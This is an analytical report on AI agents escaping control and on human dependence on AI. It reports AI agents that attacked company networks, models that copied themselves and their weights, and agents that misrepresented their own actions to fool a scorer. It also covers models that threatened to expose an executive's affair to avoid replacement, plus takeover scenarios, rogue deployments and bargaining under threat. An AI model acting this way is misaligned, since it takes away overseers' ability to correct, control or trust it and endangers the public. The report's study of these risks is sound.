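The lack of defenders is probably the most important condition. A good security team has a fair chance of noticing an intruder within 15 hours. But OpenAI had a security team and monitoring software in July, and its agents still spent about six days attacking its internal network before the alert. Real networks also differ from Zero Energy in ways that could help attackers or defenders. The simulation lacked the cloud services that most companies rely on and the old, neglected machines that many have.

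### Copying a model and finding somewhere to run it

An AI agent that breaks into a computer may still be unable to run there, because it needs its own model files and suitable hardware. In 2024 Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported that two downloadable models, from Meta and Alibaba, started a separate working copy of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials respectively. Both models already had their files and suitable hardware, so the trials tested only a small part of what an agent would have to do to run on a computer it broke into.

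AISI's *RepliBench* (Black and colleagues, 2025) tested more of the steps. For 15 of the 20 kinds of task, the best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts. Models could rent cloud machines and copy model weights out of systems with simple security. They struggled to pass identity checks and to set up lasting copies of themselves.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports later experiments in which models broke into computers and copied themselves without human help. It warns that even people with few resources may soon be able to release agents that spread this way. The most capable models would be harder to spread, according to the paper, because agents would have to steal or recreate the weights and would need a lot of specialised hardware. The paper predicts that both barriers will weaken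 as small downloadable models improve and developers find cheaper ways to run large ones.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Ortutay that an AI takeover of the internet is unlikely soon because today's best models need "massive data centers" and very few places could host them. He said he would take the fear more seriously if there were evidence that these models could replicate themselves on other systems. The recent experiments provide some of that evidence, but the hardware these models need is still scarce.

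Running DeepSeek-V3, a large downloadable model from 2024, would take about 840 gigabytes of memory, by a rough estimate. Its technical report gives its size as 671 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). DeepSeek released them at about one byte each, so they fill roughly 671 gigabytes. The estimate adds a quarter to that for the text the model is working on.

Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy needs at least eleven chips. Two full servers, or sixteen chips, is more realistic because H100s usually come in servers of eight and exchange data much more slowly between servers than within one. Every sixteen stolen chips could therefore run one copy. The table also includes a compressed version of V3, which needs half the memory and works slightly less well. It adds a hypothetical model with 5 trillion parameters because the leading companies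 don't publish the sizes of their models.

| Model | Memory for one copy | Chips for one copy | Copies on 1,000 chips | Copies on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3, compressed | 420 GB | 8 | 125 | 1,250 |
| V3, as released | 840 GB | 16 | 62 | 625 |
| Invented larger model | 6,250 GB | 80 | 12 | 125 |

One copy of a model can serve many agents in turn. If each copy served fifty, 24 copies could run as many agents as used the message board in July. Those copies would need 384 chips for V3 or 1,920 for the larger model.

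These figures support Thickstun in one respect. They are for whole servers with fast connections, and 10,000 chips scattered one at a time across other people's desktops might not run a single copy at a useful speed. A school or a water company rarely owns even one suitable server, so agents that broke into thousands of ordinary networks could steal data or do damage but would find almost nowhere to run. But a single copy needs a few servers rather than a massive data centre, and newer chips hold more than twice as much memory.

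Stealing weights may also become less necessary. AISI found in 2026 that two leading downloadable models were about as good at hacking as closed models from four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, anyone with the chips to run it could have a model with GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability sometime in 2027.

### Rogue deployments inside AI companies

A rogue deployment seems most feasible inside the company that made the model. Hardware is scarce in most places, but some clusters at AI companies hold more than 100,000 chips, so a group using 384 chips would take up less than 0.4% of one cluster. These companies also store the models' weights, and AI agents already do much of the work there.

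In early 2026, METR assessed this possibility with access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and to private information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) recounts its conclusion that agents at AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. The finding is cautious because it falls short of a demonstration, and a minimal deployment might be a few agents that somebody finds within days. The Hugging Face incident later provided evidence of both ability and motive.

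Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the incident, is much more alarmed. Six months earlier, most publicly known cases of AI cheating involved a single agent that edited a test or found an answer file. In a personal essay, she puts July's events more than halfway between those cases and a full AI takeover. She expects agents to be able to maintain a hidden deployment inside an AI company by about early 2027.

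In her scenario, the hidden agents recruit newer and more capable models and weaken the systems meant to detect them. The company, unaware, hands over more of its work to AI until the group effectively runs the company and shapes each new model. By then, governments and armies depend on those models, and the group can seize power by force. The scenario combines acquisition with drift, since people give the agents the rest of the machines after the agents take the first ones without permission.

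Each of these steps could fail, and Cotra presents the scenario as plausible rather than certain. Newer models might refuse to join, as some agents did in July. Somebody might also notice that a few hundred chips were doing work that didn't belong to any project.

The agents' attempts at concealment are the best evidence for Cotra's view. They researched ways to alter the records of their own actions, and METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined misrepresented at least one action. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and the cases METR saw were small. Cotra points out that investigators would read the same records, so agents that wanted to hide from people could have used similar methods. Her worry is reasonable, but nobody has observed agents hiding from people on that scale.

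### The warning about a botnet

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that a group of agents as misaligned as those in July but more capable might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet within 6 to 12 months, and could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A botnet is a network of computers that someone secretly controls through malicious software. Amodei gave this risk as one reason to slow the development of more capable models.

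In *Some of All Fears*, the sports and technology writer Andrew Sharp (2026) finds such warnings irresponsible. He recalls that in 2019 Amodei and others at OpenAI thought GPT-2, which now looks primitive, was too dangerous to release. He also argues that these predictions assume people will be helpless. Banks, for example, keep offline backups so that they can recover from an attack on their records. Sharp can imagine agents that one day live on rented machines and pay for them through scams, but he doubts that they would have malicious aims of their own.

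Amodei's record is a reason to discount his dates, but not to think the attack is impossible. Sharp also wrote before AISI published its results on Zero Energy. Sharp's point about backups seems stronger, because backups would limit the damage however capable the attackers were.

Thickstun's objection about hardware applies less well to a botnet than to copies of a model. An infected camera or home router can't run a large model, but it can carry out commands from one that runs elsewhere. Mirai, a botnet that three young men ran in 2016, controlled about 600,000 devices at its peak, mostly cameras, routers and video recorders. Its attacks made many popular websites unreachable for much of a day. A capable group of AI agents might need only a few servers to direct a far larger network of infected devices.

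But such a network would depend on those few servers. If people found the servers and switched them off, no model would be directing the infected devices, though the devices would still need cleaning. The agents could protect themselves by spreading copies across many sites, but they would then face the shortage of chips again.

Taking over "the entire internet" also seems unlikely because its parts differ so much. Ortutay notes that large companies can repair flaws quickly, while hospitals, schools and water systems may take years. A botnet mainly of neglected machines seems more plausible, and it could still do serious harm. The period Amodei named runs from March to September 2027, so it is too early to judge his forecast.

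### Getting the agents out

The agents are easiest to remove while they run only on their developer's machines. The developer stops them, cancels the passwords they used and rebuilds the systems they reached. Even this disrupted OpenAI's work considerably, because it paused some of its training and was still holding back its largest planned run in late August. OpenAI now expects staff to pause suspicious activity within 30 minutes of the most serious alerts unless they can show the alert is false.

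If copies had spread to other companies' data centres, the owners would have to find and stop them all, or a surviving copy might spread again. Suitable chips are scarce, so investigators would have relatively few places to search. Anthony Aguirre told Ortutay that agents that had moved to rented or hacked hardware could no longer be unplugged. Their original developer couldn't switch them off, but the hardware's owner still could if it knew they were there. Copies would be hardest to remove in a country whose government refused to cooperate.

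*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) is a preliminary study for the research organisation RAND. It examines drastic measures that one country could in principle take quickly and alone if a rogue AI had already spread around the world and threatened an imminent catastrophe.

One way to shut down computing that AI systems have taken over is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. The electromagnetic pulse can damage electronics over a huge area. An American test in 1962 put out streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away. A pulse strong enough to disable data centres would probably also disable power grids, hospitals and water pumps, while shielded machines might survive. Another nuclear power could also mistake the explosion for an attack, and Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025) lists nuclear retaliation among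 the dangers.

A government could also try to shut down the internet. Thousands of organisations in many countries run its parts, so a complete shutdown would be nearly impossible. It would also be economically devastating. A shutdown would separate the copies from each other and from any botnet, but each copy could keep running where it was, and defenders would lose the network they needed to coordinate their search.

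The remaining option is to use another AI system to hunt down the rogue one. This might do far less damage, but people would have to build and test the second system in advance, and it would have to be better at finding the rogue system's copies than those copies were at hiding. It would also need access to the same machines. Unless their owners agreed, the government would be spreading its own software through other people's computers, and could lose control of that software too.

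Vermeer finds no reliable remedy among these options. The rule for switching off a data centre applies here too: a government should shut down the internet only if it expects to lose more by waiting. Early on, when a shutdown would work best, officials would have little idea how likely a catastrophe was. Gruetzemacher observes that research on losing control of AI deals almost entirely with prevention, so officials would also have few detailed plans to choose from.

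Defenders might not know who was attacking them. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants played senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and identifying the attacker was a central need. A government that mistook the agents for a foreign army's hackers might retaliate against a country that had not attacked it. In July, OpenAI took four days after Hugging Face's announcement to find evidence that its own agents were responsible.

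Agents spread widely enough to make every remedy this costly would also be in a position to bargain.

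## How dependence weakens a bargaining position

Depending on AI agents can weaken people's bargaining position even if the agents never spread and have no goals of their own. A hospital that can't run without its agents will probably pay its supplier more when it next renews the contract than a hospital that can. Sociologists, economists and political scientists worked out most of the reasons decades ago, in studies of families, factories and states.

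### Power as the other side's dependence

In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the sociologist Richard Emerson proposed that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. That dependence rises with how much B wants something A controls, and falls with how easily B could get it elsewhere, allowing for the difficulty of switching. Emerson objected to calling anyone simply "powerful", because a person may dominate one acquaintance and give way to another.

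Dependence usually runs both ways, and the side that depends less has the advantage. In one of Emerson's examples, two children have only each other to play with, so they take turns. Then a third child moves in and befriends just one of them. The child with the new friend now depends less on his old playmate, who starts agreeing to his proposals more often. Emerson expected this to happen even if none of the children understood why.

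Emerson argued that the power created by dependence exists even when it isn't used. It is hard to measure because it becomes visible only when the stronger side asks for something the weaker side would rather refuse. A supplier that has never made an unwelcome demand might have a lot of leverage or none at all.

The economist Albert Hirschman had already applied similar reasoning to countries in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). A country that can interrupt trade has power over any partner that gains a lot from the trade and can't easily replace it. By 1938 Germany bought more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria supplied less than 2% of Germany's imports, so a break in trade would have hurt Bulgaria far more than Germany. Germany had built up this position partly by paying good prices, which gave Bulgarian exporters a strong reason to want friendly relations.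 An AI supplier could gain similar power by selling agents that are cheap and work well.

### What each side gets if talks fail

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash considered two parties who can gain by cooperating but must first agree on how to share the gain. Each has a fallback, which is what it gets if they don't agree. Nash listed conditions that a settlement between rational bargainers should meet. The bargainers shouldn't pass up an outcome that both prefer. Bargainers in identical positions should gain equally. Removing options they wouldn't have chosen shouldn't change the result, and neither should changing the units used to measure either party's satisfaction.

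The only rule that meets all these conditions is to choose the outcome that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks. If they are dividing money, and each side values every extra dollar as much as the last, each gets its fallback plus half of what is left after both fallbacks are subtracted.

Suppose people and an AI side can produce 100 a year by running some computing together. People could get 60 without the AI side, and it could get 10 without them. Cooperation therefore adds 30. Each side gains half of that, or 15, so people end up with 75 and the AI side with 25. The product of their gains is 225. If people got 80 instead, the gains would be 20 and 10, and their product would be only 200.

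Some years later, people no longer have their engineers or older systems. If they stopped using the AI systems, they would now be left with 10 after the exit cost. Meanwhile, the AI side has found other customers and could get 40 elsewhere.

| Situation | People's fallback | AI side's fallback | Left to share | People get | AI side gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can manage alone | 60 | 10 | 30 | 75 | 25 |
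| People have become dependent | 10 | 10 | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| The AI side also has other customers | 10 | 40 | 50 | 35 | 65 |

People's share has fallen from 75 to 35, but the total is still 100. Their share falls by half a unit for every unit their own fallback loses and for every unit the other side's fallback gains. People's weaker fallback therefore accounts for 25 of the 40 units they lost, and the AI side's new customers account for the other 15.

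The supplier doesn't need to make a threat, because both negotiators know the consequences of a refusal. The hospital's director might agree to a higher fee, or drop a complaint about privacy, even if the supplier never mentions disconnection.

Nash assumed that both sides are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences, but real negotiators are not. A supplier that overestimates the hospital's ability to cope will ask for less than it could get, and one that underestimates it may ask for so much that the talks collapse. A side that fears a breakdown also tends to settle for less than half the gain.

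The outcome also depends on whether people can use their fallback during a dispute. Suppose both sides would get only 10 while a dispute lasted, and people could get 60 only by leaving for good and adopting a replacement. Later versions of the theory predict that the two sides would split the 100 equally if people had no replacement. Since people would leave rather than accept 50, the AI side raises its offer to 60, but it has no reason to go higher. People therefore get 60 instead of 75. So a fallback that works during a dispute, such as paper charts that nurses use every week, strengthens a negotiator more than an equally good system that the hospital could adopt only by ending the contract.

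### Investing first and renegotiating later

A customer may have many possible suppliers before it signs a contract and only one afterwards. This can lead to what economists call the hold-up problem, in which one side invests in something that is worth much more within the relationship than outside it, and the other then demands better terms.

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) describes a printer who installs a press for a publisher at $5,500 a day. The press costs him $4,000 a day to own and $1,500 to run, so he just breaks even. The only other publisher interested in the press would pay $3,500. Once the press is in place, the first publisher can claim that sales are poor and cut the payment almost to $3,500, saving itself nearly $2,000 a day. The printer would still do best to accept, because he has already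 bought the press and would earn less by moving it.

The printer can also hold up the publisher. If the publisher can't find another press at short notice, the printer can invent breakdowns or maintenance costs and ask for more than $5,500. This is hard to prove, and even a clear contract gives limited protection, because the newspaper goes unprinted during the legal dispute. Klein and colleagues suggest this is one reason newspapers generally own their presses, while book publishers, who can wait for another printer, generally don't.

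Operators of hospital records and payment systems can't wait either. If an operator has rebuilt its software around one company's agents, that investment would lose much of its value with any other supplier's agents. The company could then raise its fees, or fix faults slowly until the operator agreed to a longer contract.

Customers can protect themselves by keeping standby facilities, signing long contracts or owning the supplier. Klein and colleagues also emphasize reputation, because a supplier that exploits one customer will lose future business. That risk should restrain AI companies while they are competing for new customers, but it would restrain them much less once most customers had committed and couldn't afford to leave.

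AI companies have faced the hold-up problem themselves. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, described in 2025 how OpenAI had obtained cheap computing from Microsoft in return for billions of dollars in cloud commitments and a share of its future revenue. By then each could seriously harm the other. Microsoft could in effect block OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company, and OpenAI's board could invoke a clause to withhold its most advanced technology from Microsoft.

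Microsoft and OpenAI settled that October. Microsoft received about 27% of the restructured company and OpenAI's promise to buy another $250 billion in cloud services, and gave up its right to be offered OpenAI's new computing contracts first. Neither side carried out its threat, and both got a good deal of what they wanted, which is roughly what Emerson's and Nash's theories predict when each side depends on the other.

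Suppliers can be the weaker side. The AI Now Institute found that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, was heavily in debt and depended almost entirely on big technology companies such as Microsoft while also trying to compete with them.

### Who is on the other side

The AI side in the worked example could be the company that supplies the agents. The company would mostly want money, but it might also ask for data or for a government's help against its competitors.

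An AI company has to obey the law of its home country, so its customers could also find themselves bargaining with that country's government. In June 2026, a US government order took Anthropic's two best models offline. Officials weren't trying to extract anything from Anthropic's customers, but they could later use the same power to do so.

The other side could also be AI systems acting on goals that nobody gave them, but much more would have to be true for this to count as bargaining. The systems would need fairly stable preferences. Nash's theory requires a bargainer to be able to rank any two prospects, and to prefer A to C if it prefers A to B and B to C. An agent that resists shutdown under one set of instructions and welcomes it under another doesn't meet this condition. A system's goals would also have to last long enough for it to benefit from whatever people conceded.

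The systems would have to make their behaviour depend on people's answer, too. A server that crashes causes harm, but it can't offer to stop crashing in exchange for something. The systems would also have to prefer a deal to what they could get without one, because a system that could take everything it wanted wouldn't need to negotiate. If there were thousands of copies of a system, a promise from one would mean little unless it could commit the others. And each side would need some reason to think the other would keep its word.

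Models have met a few of these conditions in experiments. In 2025 Anthropic gave models from several companies control of an email account at an imaginary firm, where they learned that an executive planned to replace them and that he was having an affair. Many threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the plan, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs in one version of the experiment. These threats were conditional demands, made in pursuit of a goal nobody had given the models. But the researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, and the models had to keep the goal for only one short episode. Investigators reported no demands from the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

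Companies and states clearly can bargain, and there is more than a century of evidence about what they gain from controlling infrastructure.

### Control of networks

Political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) introduced the term "weaponized interdependence" for the use of economic networks to coerce other countries. Networks for money and information tend to grow around a few hubs, because people want to join the network that others already use. Companies usually build the hubs for efficiency or profit, but a state with authority over a hub can use it to watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") and to cut others off (the "chokepoint effect"). Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the idea explicitly in terms of bargaining advantage.

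A state with a network hub on its territory also needs laws and agencies that let it use the hub to gather information or cut other countries off. Farrell and Newman argue that the United States could make internet companies hand over information but had no domestic institutions for ordering them to cut another country off. Their account competes with an older view, associated with Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, that dependence in such networks is largely mutual and makes coercion less attractive.

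Before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly on the communications that international trade relied on, including undersea telegraph cables, and planned to use it to disrupt its enemies' economies. Germany responded by developing wireless, which let it keep sending messages abroad after a British ship cut its cables in the Channel in August 1914. This partly freed Germany from Britain's power to cut off its communications, but Britain could still listen to wireless signals and to cables that neutral countries ran through British territory. In 1917 it intercepted the Zimmermann telegram, in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States.

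In the 1970s the New York bank that became Citibank developed a system called MARTI for sending payment messages. Other banks worried about depending on a competitor's system, so a group of European and American banks built their own, SWIFT, with headquarters near Brussels. By 1977 about 500 firms in 22 countries were using it. The banks had avoided that dependence, but SWIFT eventually became a hub that governments could use.

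SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 to comply with European Union sanctions, and the economic pressure helped bring about the 2015 nuclear agreement. After President Trump left that agreement in 2018 and restored American sanctions, SWIFT suspended Iranian banks again, although European governments opposed the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany set up a separate channel for trade with Iran, but it completed only one transaction before closing in 2023, so the cutoff was very hard to get around. But Iran expanded its uranium enrichment instead of accepting American terms, so even severe leverage doesn't guarantee a concession.

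Russia's leverage over Europe faded much faster. In 2021 Russia supplied more than 40% of the European Union's gas imports, and in 2022 it cut most of its pipeline deliveries. Gas prices briefly rose to more than ten times their usual level, and governments spent hundreds of billions of euros protecting households and firms. Europe still supported Ukraine. It used less gas and bought more from other countries, and Germany built its first import terminal for liquefied gas in less than a year. By 2023 Russia's share of imports was down to about 15%, and its gas company, Gazprom, reported its first annual loss in over twenty years.

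Russia lost its leverage over Europe by using it. Europe could adapt partly because gas from Norway or Texas works as well as gas from Siberia. AI agents that have spent ten years rewriting a hospital's records system would be harder to replace with a competitor's.

A smaller case involves cloud services. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said that it had never suspended its services to the court. Whatever had happened to Khan's account, the court had seen that it might lose access to its other accounts, and later that year it decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package.

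Emerson listed four ways a weaker party can restore the balance, and these cases include the first three. It can want the thing less, as Europe did when it cut its use of gas. It can find another source, as Germany did with wireless. It can join with others in the same position, as the banks did. Or it can make the stronger party want something from it in return.

### AI coercion between states

Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* (2026) defines AI coercion as using or withholding AI systems, networks and hardware to influence another nation. Power grids, banks, hospitals and armies increasingly run on AI, and most of the advanced supply is in the United States and China. By the article's count, American institutions produced 40 notable AI models and Europe produced three. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, which chips and data centres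 need, and has already restricted exports.

Individual companies can have this leverage too. Ukraine's army relies on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Just Security regards Musk's control over Starlink's coverage as a preview of what AI suppliers could do. In March 2025 Musk wrote that Ukraine's front line would collapse if he turned Starlink off, then wrote later that day that he would never do so. He may well have meant it, but Ukraine still had no comparable service to turn to.

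The article goes too far in claiming that "the mere fact of dependence creates leverage". A supplier that wants a concession must also be able to bear the loss of its customer, and Russia's experience shows how large that loss can be. The article also overstates the contrast with oil. It says commodity trade has relatively few chokepoints, but also that a fifth of the world's oil and gas passes through the Strait of Hormuz, which war has disrupted.

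How fast a cut-off would hurt depends on what the supplier withholds. A power station that loses its gas stops almost at once. A data centre that can't buy more chips keeps running the ones it has for years, so export controls on chips mainly limit a country's growth. Just Security notes that solar panels similarly keep working for 25 to 30 years after installation. A country that has downloaded a model can also keep using it. Agents that run on a foreign company's servers are more like gas, since the company could withdraw them the same day.

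The article recommends that most countries spread their dependence among trusted partners who give each other legal guarantees. It rejects both complete self-sufficiency, which very few could achieve, and passive acceptance of dependence. Its model is the International Energy Agency, which industrial countries founded after the 1973 oil crisis. The agency's members must hold emergency reserves and act together when supplies fail. The article also advises countries to become indispensable at some stage of making AI, which is Emerson's method of making the stronger side want something from the weaker one. The Netherlands already has this advantage because of ASML's machines.

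Some countries are trying to adapt. France's defence ministry has hired the French company Mistral so that it can keep military intelligence on French servers. Canada has committed $2 billion to domestic AI infrastructure, but American cloud companies, which are subject to American law, operate key facilities. The economist Barry Eichengreen, writing on interest.co.nz, links the wider trend to what Hirschman called the supply effect, in which countries use trade to build up reserves and deal with reliable partners. He sees it today in stockpiles of rare earths and in efforts to make more chips at home. The work of AI agents is harder to stockpile, since a hospital, for example, can't store next year's repairs.

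### Slow losses and sudden threats

Drift weakens people's fallback a little each time an engineer leaves or an old system shuts down, so they get slightly worse terms from the same supplier at each renewal. Acquisition without permission adds a new party that may be able to do damage immediately, even if people have kept a good fallback.

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to situations involving threats. Each side can choose what it will do if the talks fail, which changes what both sides would get without a deal. A threat can help the side that makes it even if carrying it out would hurt that side, provided it would hurt the other side more.

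Suppose the original fallbacks were 60 for people and 10 for the AI side, but the AI side is now a group of hidden agents that could corrupt people's backup systems. An attack would cut people's fallback to 20, and people would then hunt the agents down, leaving them with nothing. Cooperation now adds 80, which the two sides split equally, so people get 60 and the agents get 40. People get 15 less than before, even though an attack would ruin the agents. The threat works only if people believe the agents would carry it out.

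Criminals already bargain this way. In May 2021 a gang locked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for about five days and paid the gang roughly $4.4 million in bitcoin. The gang's unlocking tool was so slow that the company kept relying on its own backups. A month later the FBI recovered most of the bitcoin.

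An intruder has to reveal itself to demand anything, which starts people looking for it, and its leverage may last only until they find it. A supplier that gained leverage as people gradually came to depend on it can operate openly, and people may need years to win back what they lost.

Drift also lacks the kind of event that usually prompts people to adapt. Europe replaced Russian gas after deliveries fell, and the banks built SWIFT after a competitor built something they feared. A hospital whose fees rise by 6% a year may never have a comparable shock. The weaker side may also not react because of what Emerson called cost reduction, in which people who keep having to meet someone's demands may change their own values until the demands no longer hurt. Staff might come to regard whatever the agents' supplier wants as good practice, which would make them feel better but leave the hospital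 just as dependent.

Drift also makes sudden threats more effective. Colonial Pipeline could recover largely from its own backups, and a hospital whose nurses still use paper charts can refuse an intruder's demand for a few days while its engineers search for the intruder. A hospital that gave up its paper charts and its engineers years ago might have to pay within hours.

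## How long people keep leverage over AI systems

AI systems also depend on people, who still do nearly all the physical work behind computing and could refuse to do it. Some economists and heads of AI companies hope this mutual need will keep the relationship good for people even when AI systems are far more capable than people are. Whether it does depends on how much of that work AI systems will still need people to do, and for how long.

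### What an AI would pay for

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) turns this hope into a bargaining model. In biology, a mutualism is a relationship that benefits both partners. Mohseni asks when people would be better off dealing with AI than they were before AI existed.

In the model, people and a single AI share one unit of resources. If people get a share *x*, their payoff is 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *s* is how productive resources are for them. Each extra bit of resources helps them less than the last. Before AI, people had the whole unit and *s* was 1, so their payoff was about 0.63. AI makes resources more productive. If it raises *s* to 5, people's required share (the share that leaves them as well off as before) is only 0.2, because 5 × 0.2 = 1.

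The AI has its own goal, and its capability is how much of that goal it achieves per unit of resources. Its independence is the fraction of this output it could maintain without people's work, ranging from 0, where it can do nothing without them, to 1, where losing them makes no difference. People stop working if they get less than some minimum share, and the AI then has to manage without them.

People may also be able to harm the AI if talks fail. Mohseni measures this harm as a fraction of the most the AI could produce. Finally, the AI may care about people. Its degree of care is the weight, from 0 to 1, that it puts on their payoff rather than on its own goal.

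An AI that doesn't care about people gives them resources only to keep them working or to avoid the damage they could do. If its independence is 0.7, people's work accounts for 0.3 of its output, so it would give up at most 0.3 of the resources to keep that work, and a little more if people could also hurt it. People can be as well off under such an AI as they were before AI only while the share of its output that depends on their work, plus the damage they could do, is greater than the share of resources they need to live that well.

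| Independence | AI's need of people | Cost people can impose | Total | Can people get more than 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | No |

If people can't hurt the AI at all, exchange is enough to protect them only while the AI's independence is below 0.8 and the minimum share that keeps people working is no larger than 0.2. The third row is closer to a truce than to a mutualism, because the AI would be better off if people didn't exist, and the damage they could do is part of what protects them.

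A "yes" in the table means only that such a deal is possible. Suppose the AI needs people but dictates the terms, people can work on 5% of the resources, and they would lose half of what they had before AI if talks broke down. They would settle for about 7.6% of the resources, which would leave them half as well off as before, because refusing would be no better. Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of values. A deal that left both sides better off was possible in 62% of them, but without care the two sides reached one in only 37%. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they are not probabilities.

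An AI's capability doesn't affect how much it would pay for people's work, but the more capable it is, the smaller the share of its output people could destroy. If they could destroy three units, that would be 30% of the maximum output of an AI of capability 10 and 3% for an AI of capability 100. The worldwide shutdowns that RAND examined would do far more damage, but much of that damage would be to people themselves.

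### When only care is left

Once an AI is fully independent and people can't hurt it, only its care for them would keep them as well off as before. If an AI of capability 10 leaves people a fifth of the resources, it gives up two units of its goal and people get a payoff of 0.63. An AI with care *α* gains from this only if *α* × 0.63 is greater than (1 − *α*) × 2, so *α* has to be at least 0.76. At capability 100, the AI loses 20 units by leaving the same share, and *α* has to be at least 0.97. If the AI also dictates the terms, the required care rises to 0.84 at capability 10 and 0.98 at capability 100.

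The exact numbers depend on how one compares people's welfare with an AI's goal, and there is no natural unit for that. The trend towards 1 is more informative, but it depends on the strong assumption that the AI's goals are insatiable. This requires that, as the AI becomes more capable, an extra unit of resources becomes ever more valuable to it relative to its value to people. That might be true of an AI that wanted to discover as many prime numbers as possible, but one that wanted to run a single hospital well would eventually have all the resources it could use.

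If goals are not insatiable, people still need some care from a fully independent AI, but it doesn't have to be close to perfect. Mohseni solved the same 16,384 cases again with goals whose value didn't grow with capability, and none required care of 0.9 or more. The care required also levels off if resources become more productive in people's hands as fast as the AI becomes more capable. If productivity and capability were both 100, an AI that dictated the terms would need care of about 0.73.

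Nobody knows what kind of goals future AI systems will have. Most of today's agents work on tasks that end, but a company might well want an agent that earns as much as possible for as long as it runs.

Mohseni also assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it will need people less and they will be able to do relatively less damage to it. Both seem likely, but new kinds of work for people could keep appearing, in which case AI might never stop needing them.

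### Which people, and which AI systems

An AI would deal with many groups of people, some with more leverage than others. Suppose an AI company could put a data centre in any of twenty cities, each with its own electricians. Each city's electricians would rather accept a little less than lose the work, so the groups would undercut each other until none was better off than without a deal. Mohseni proves that this happens however badly the AI needs the work done. People gain leverage only if they control a chokepoint, an input that the AI can get from nobody else.

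In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls the chips and their supply chain. This group stays better off than before AI until the AI is 92% independent, even if the AI doesn't care about anyone. For everybody else to stay better off, the AI's care must be 0.81 even when the AI is only half independent. The gap comes from assuming that everybody else also bargains from a weaker position and would lose more in a breakdown. These assumptions seem realistic for electricians compared with ASML, but the example can't explain the inequality because it assumes it.

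Hendrycks argues that AI systems also vary, and that some versions will spread faster than others. Suppose a caring version leaves people 20% of its resources, an uncaring version leaves them nothing, and each grows in proportion to what it keeps. Monitors catch the uncaring version half the time and take away 30% of its resources. It loses 15% on average, less than the 20% the caring version gives up, so it grows faster and takes over. If monitors take 60% instead, the uncaring version loses 30% on average and dies out.

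This works less well if the monitors are AI systems from the same population, because fewer of them will report the uncaring version as it spreads. With a penalty of 60%, the uncaring version still takes over if it ever makes up more than a third of the population.

The penalty could be any loss, including customers leaving or a developer withdrawing a model. People could probably keep control of this selection as long as they could tell the two versions apart.

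### Promises from a side that is growing stronger

AI systems that expected to become independent of people could offer them generous terms today, but could not credibly promise to keep those terms, because once the systems were stronger they could demand new ones and nobody could stop them. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and use it to explain why countries fight wars that leave both sides worse off.

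Suppose people and an AI side share resources worth 100 a year for ten years. If they fight now, the fight permanently destroys a fifth of the resources, and each side has an even chance of winning all the rest. People can therefore expect 40 a year from fighting, or 400 in total.

If people don't fight now, the AI side grows stronger, and from the second year people would have only a one-in-ten chance of winning. A fight would then be worth 8 a year to people and 72 to the AI side. If the two sides keep the peace and split the 20 a year this saves, people get 18 a year. Even if the AI side let people have everything in the first year, people would collect only 262 over the decade. They would do better to fight at once, although a binding promise to share equally would give each side 500.

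Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that shifts in power like this make conflict between people and AI unusually likely. Countries have attacked rivals to prevent such shifts, as when Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. AI capabilities could grow faster than any country's power, and in sudden jumps. Some possible concessions would themselves shift power. Accepting an off switch would weaken an AI, and being allowed to improve itself would strengthen it, so a compromise on either point may not last.

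The two sides might also disagree about who would win. Goldstein points out that test scores are a poor guide to how an AI would do in a conflict, and that many people may assume AI systems will always be docile. A war might be hard to limit too. Countries at war often respect obvious limits, such as a border or the distinction between soldiers and civilians, partly because each side has something similar to protect. But AI systems may have no civilians, and their data centres may be inside human cities.

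Goldstein's analysis covers AI systems that are roughly as powerful as people, have goals that conflict with people's and can act together. He doesn't think it applies to vastly stronger systems, since they would have no need to bargain with people. He also assumes that both sides act rationally, so the analysis leaves out wars that start through anger or carelessness.

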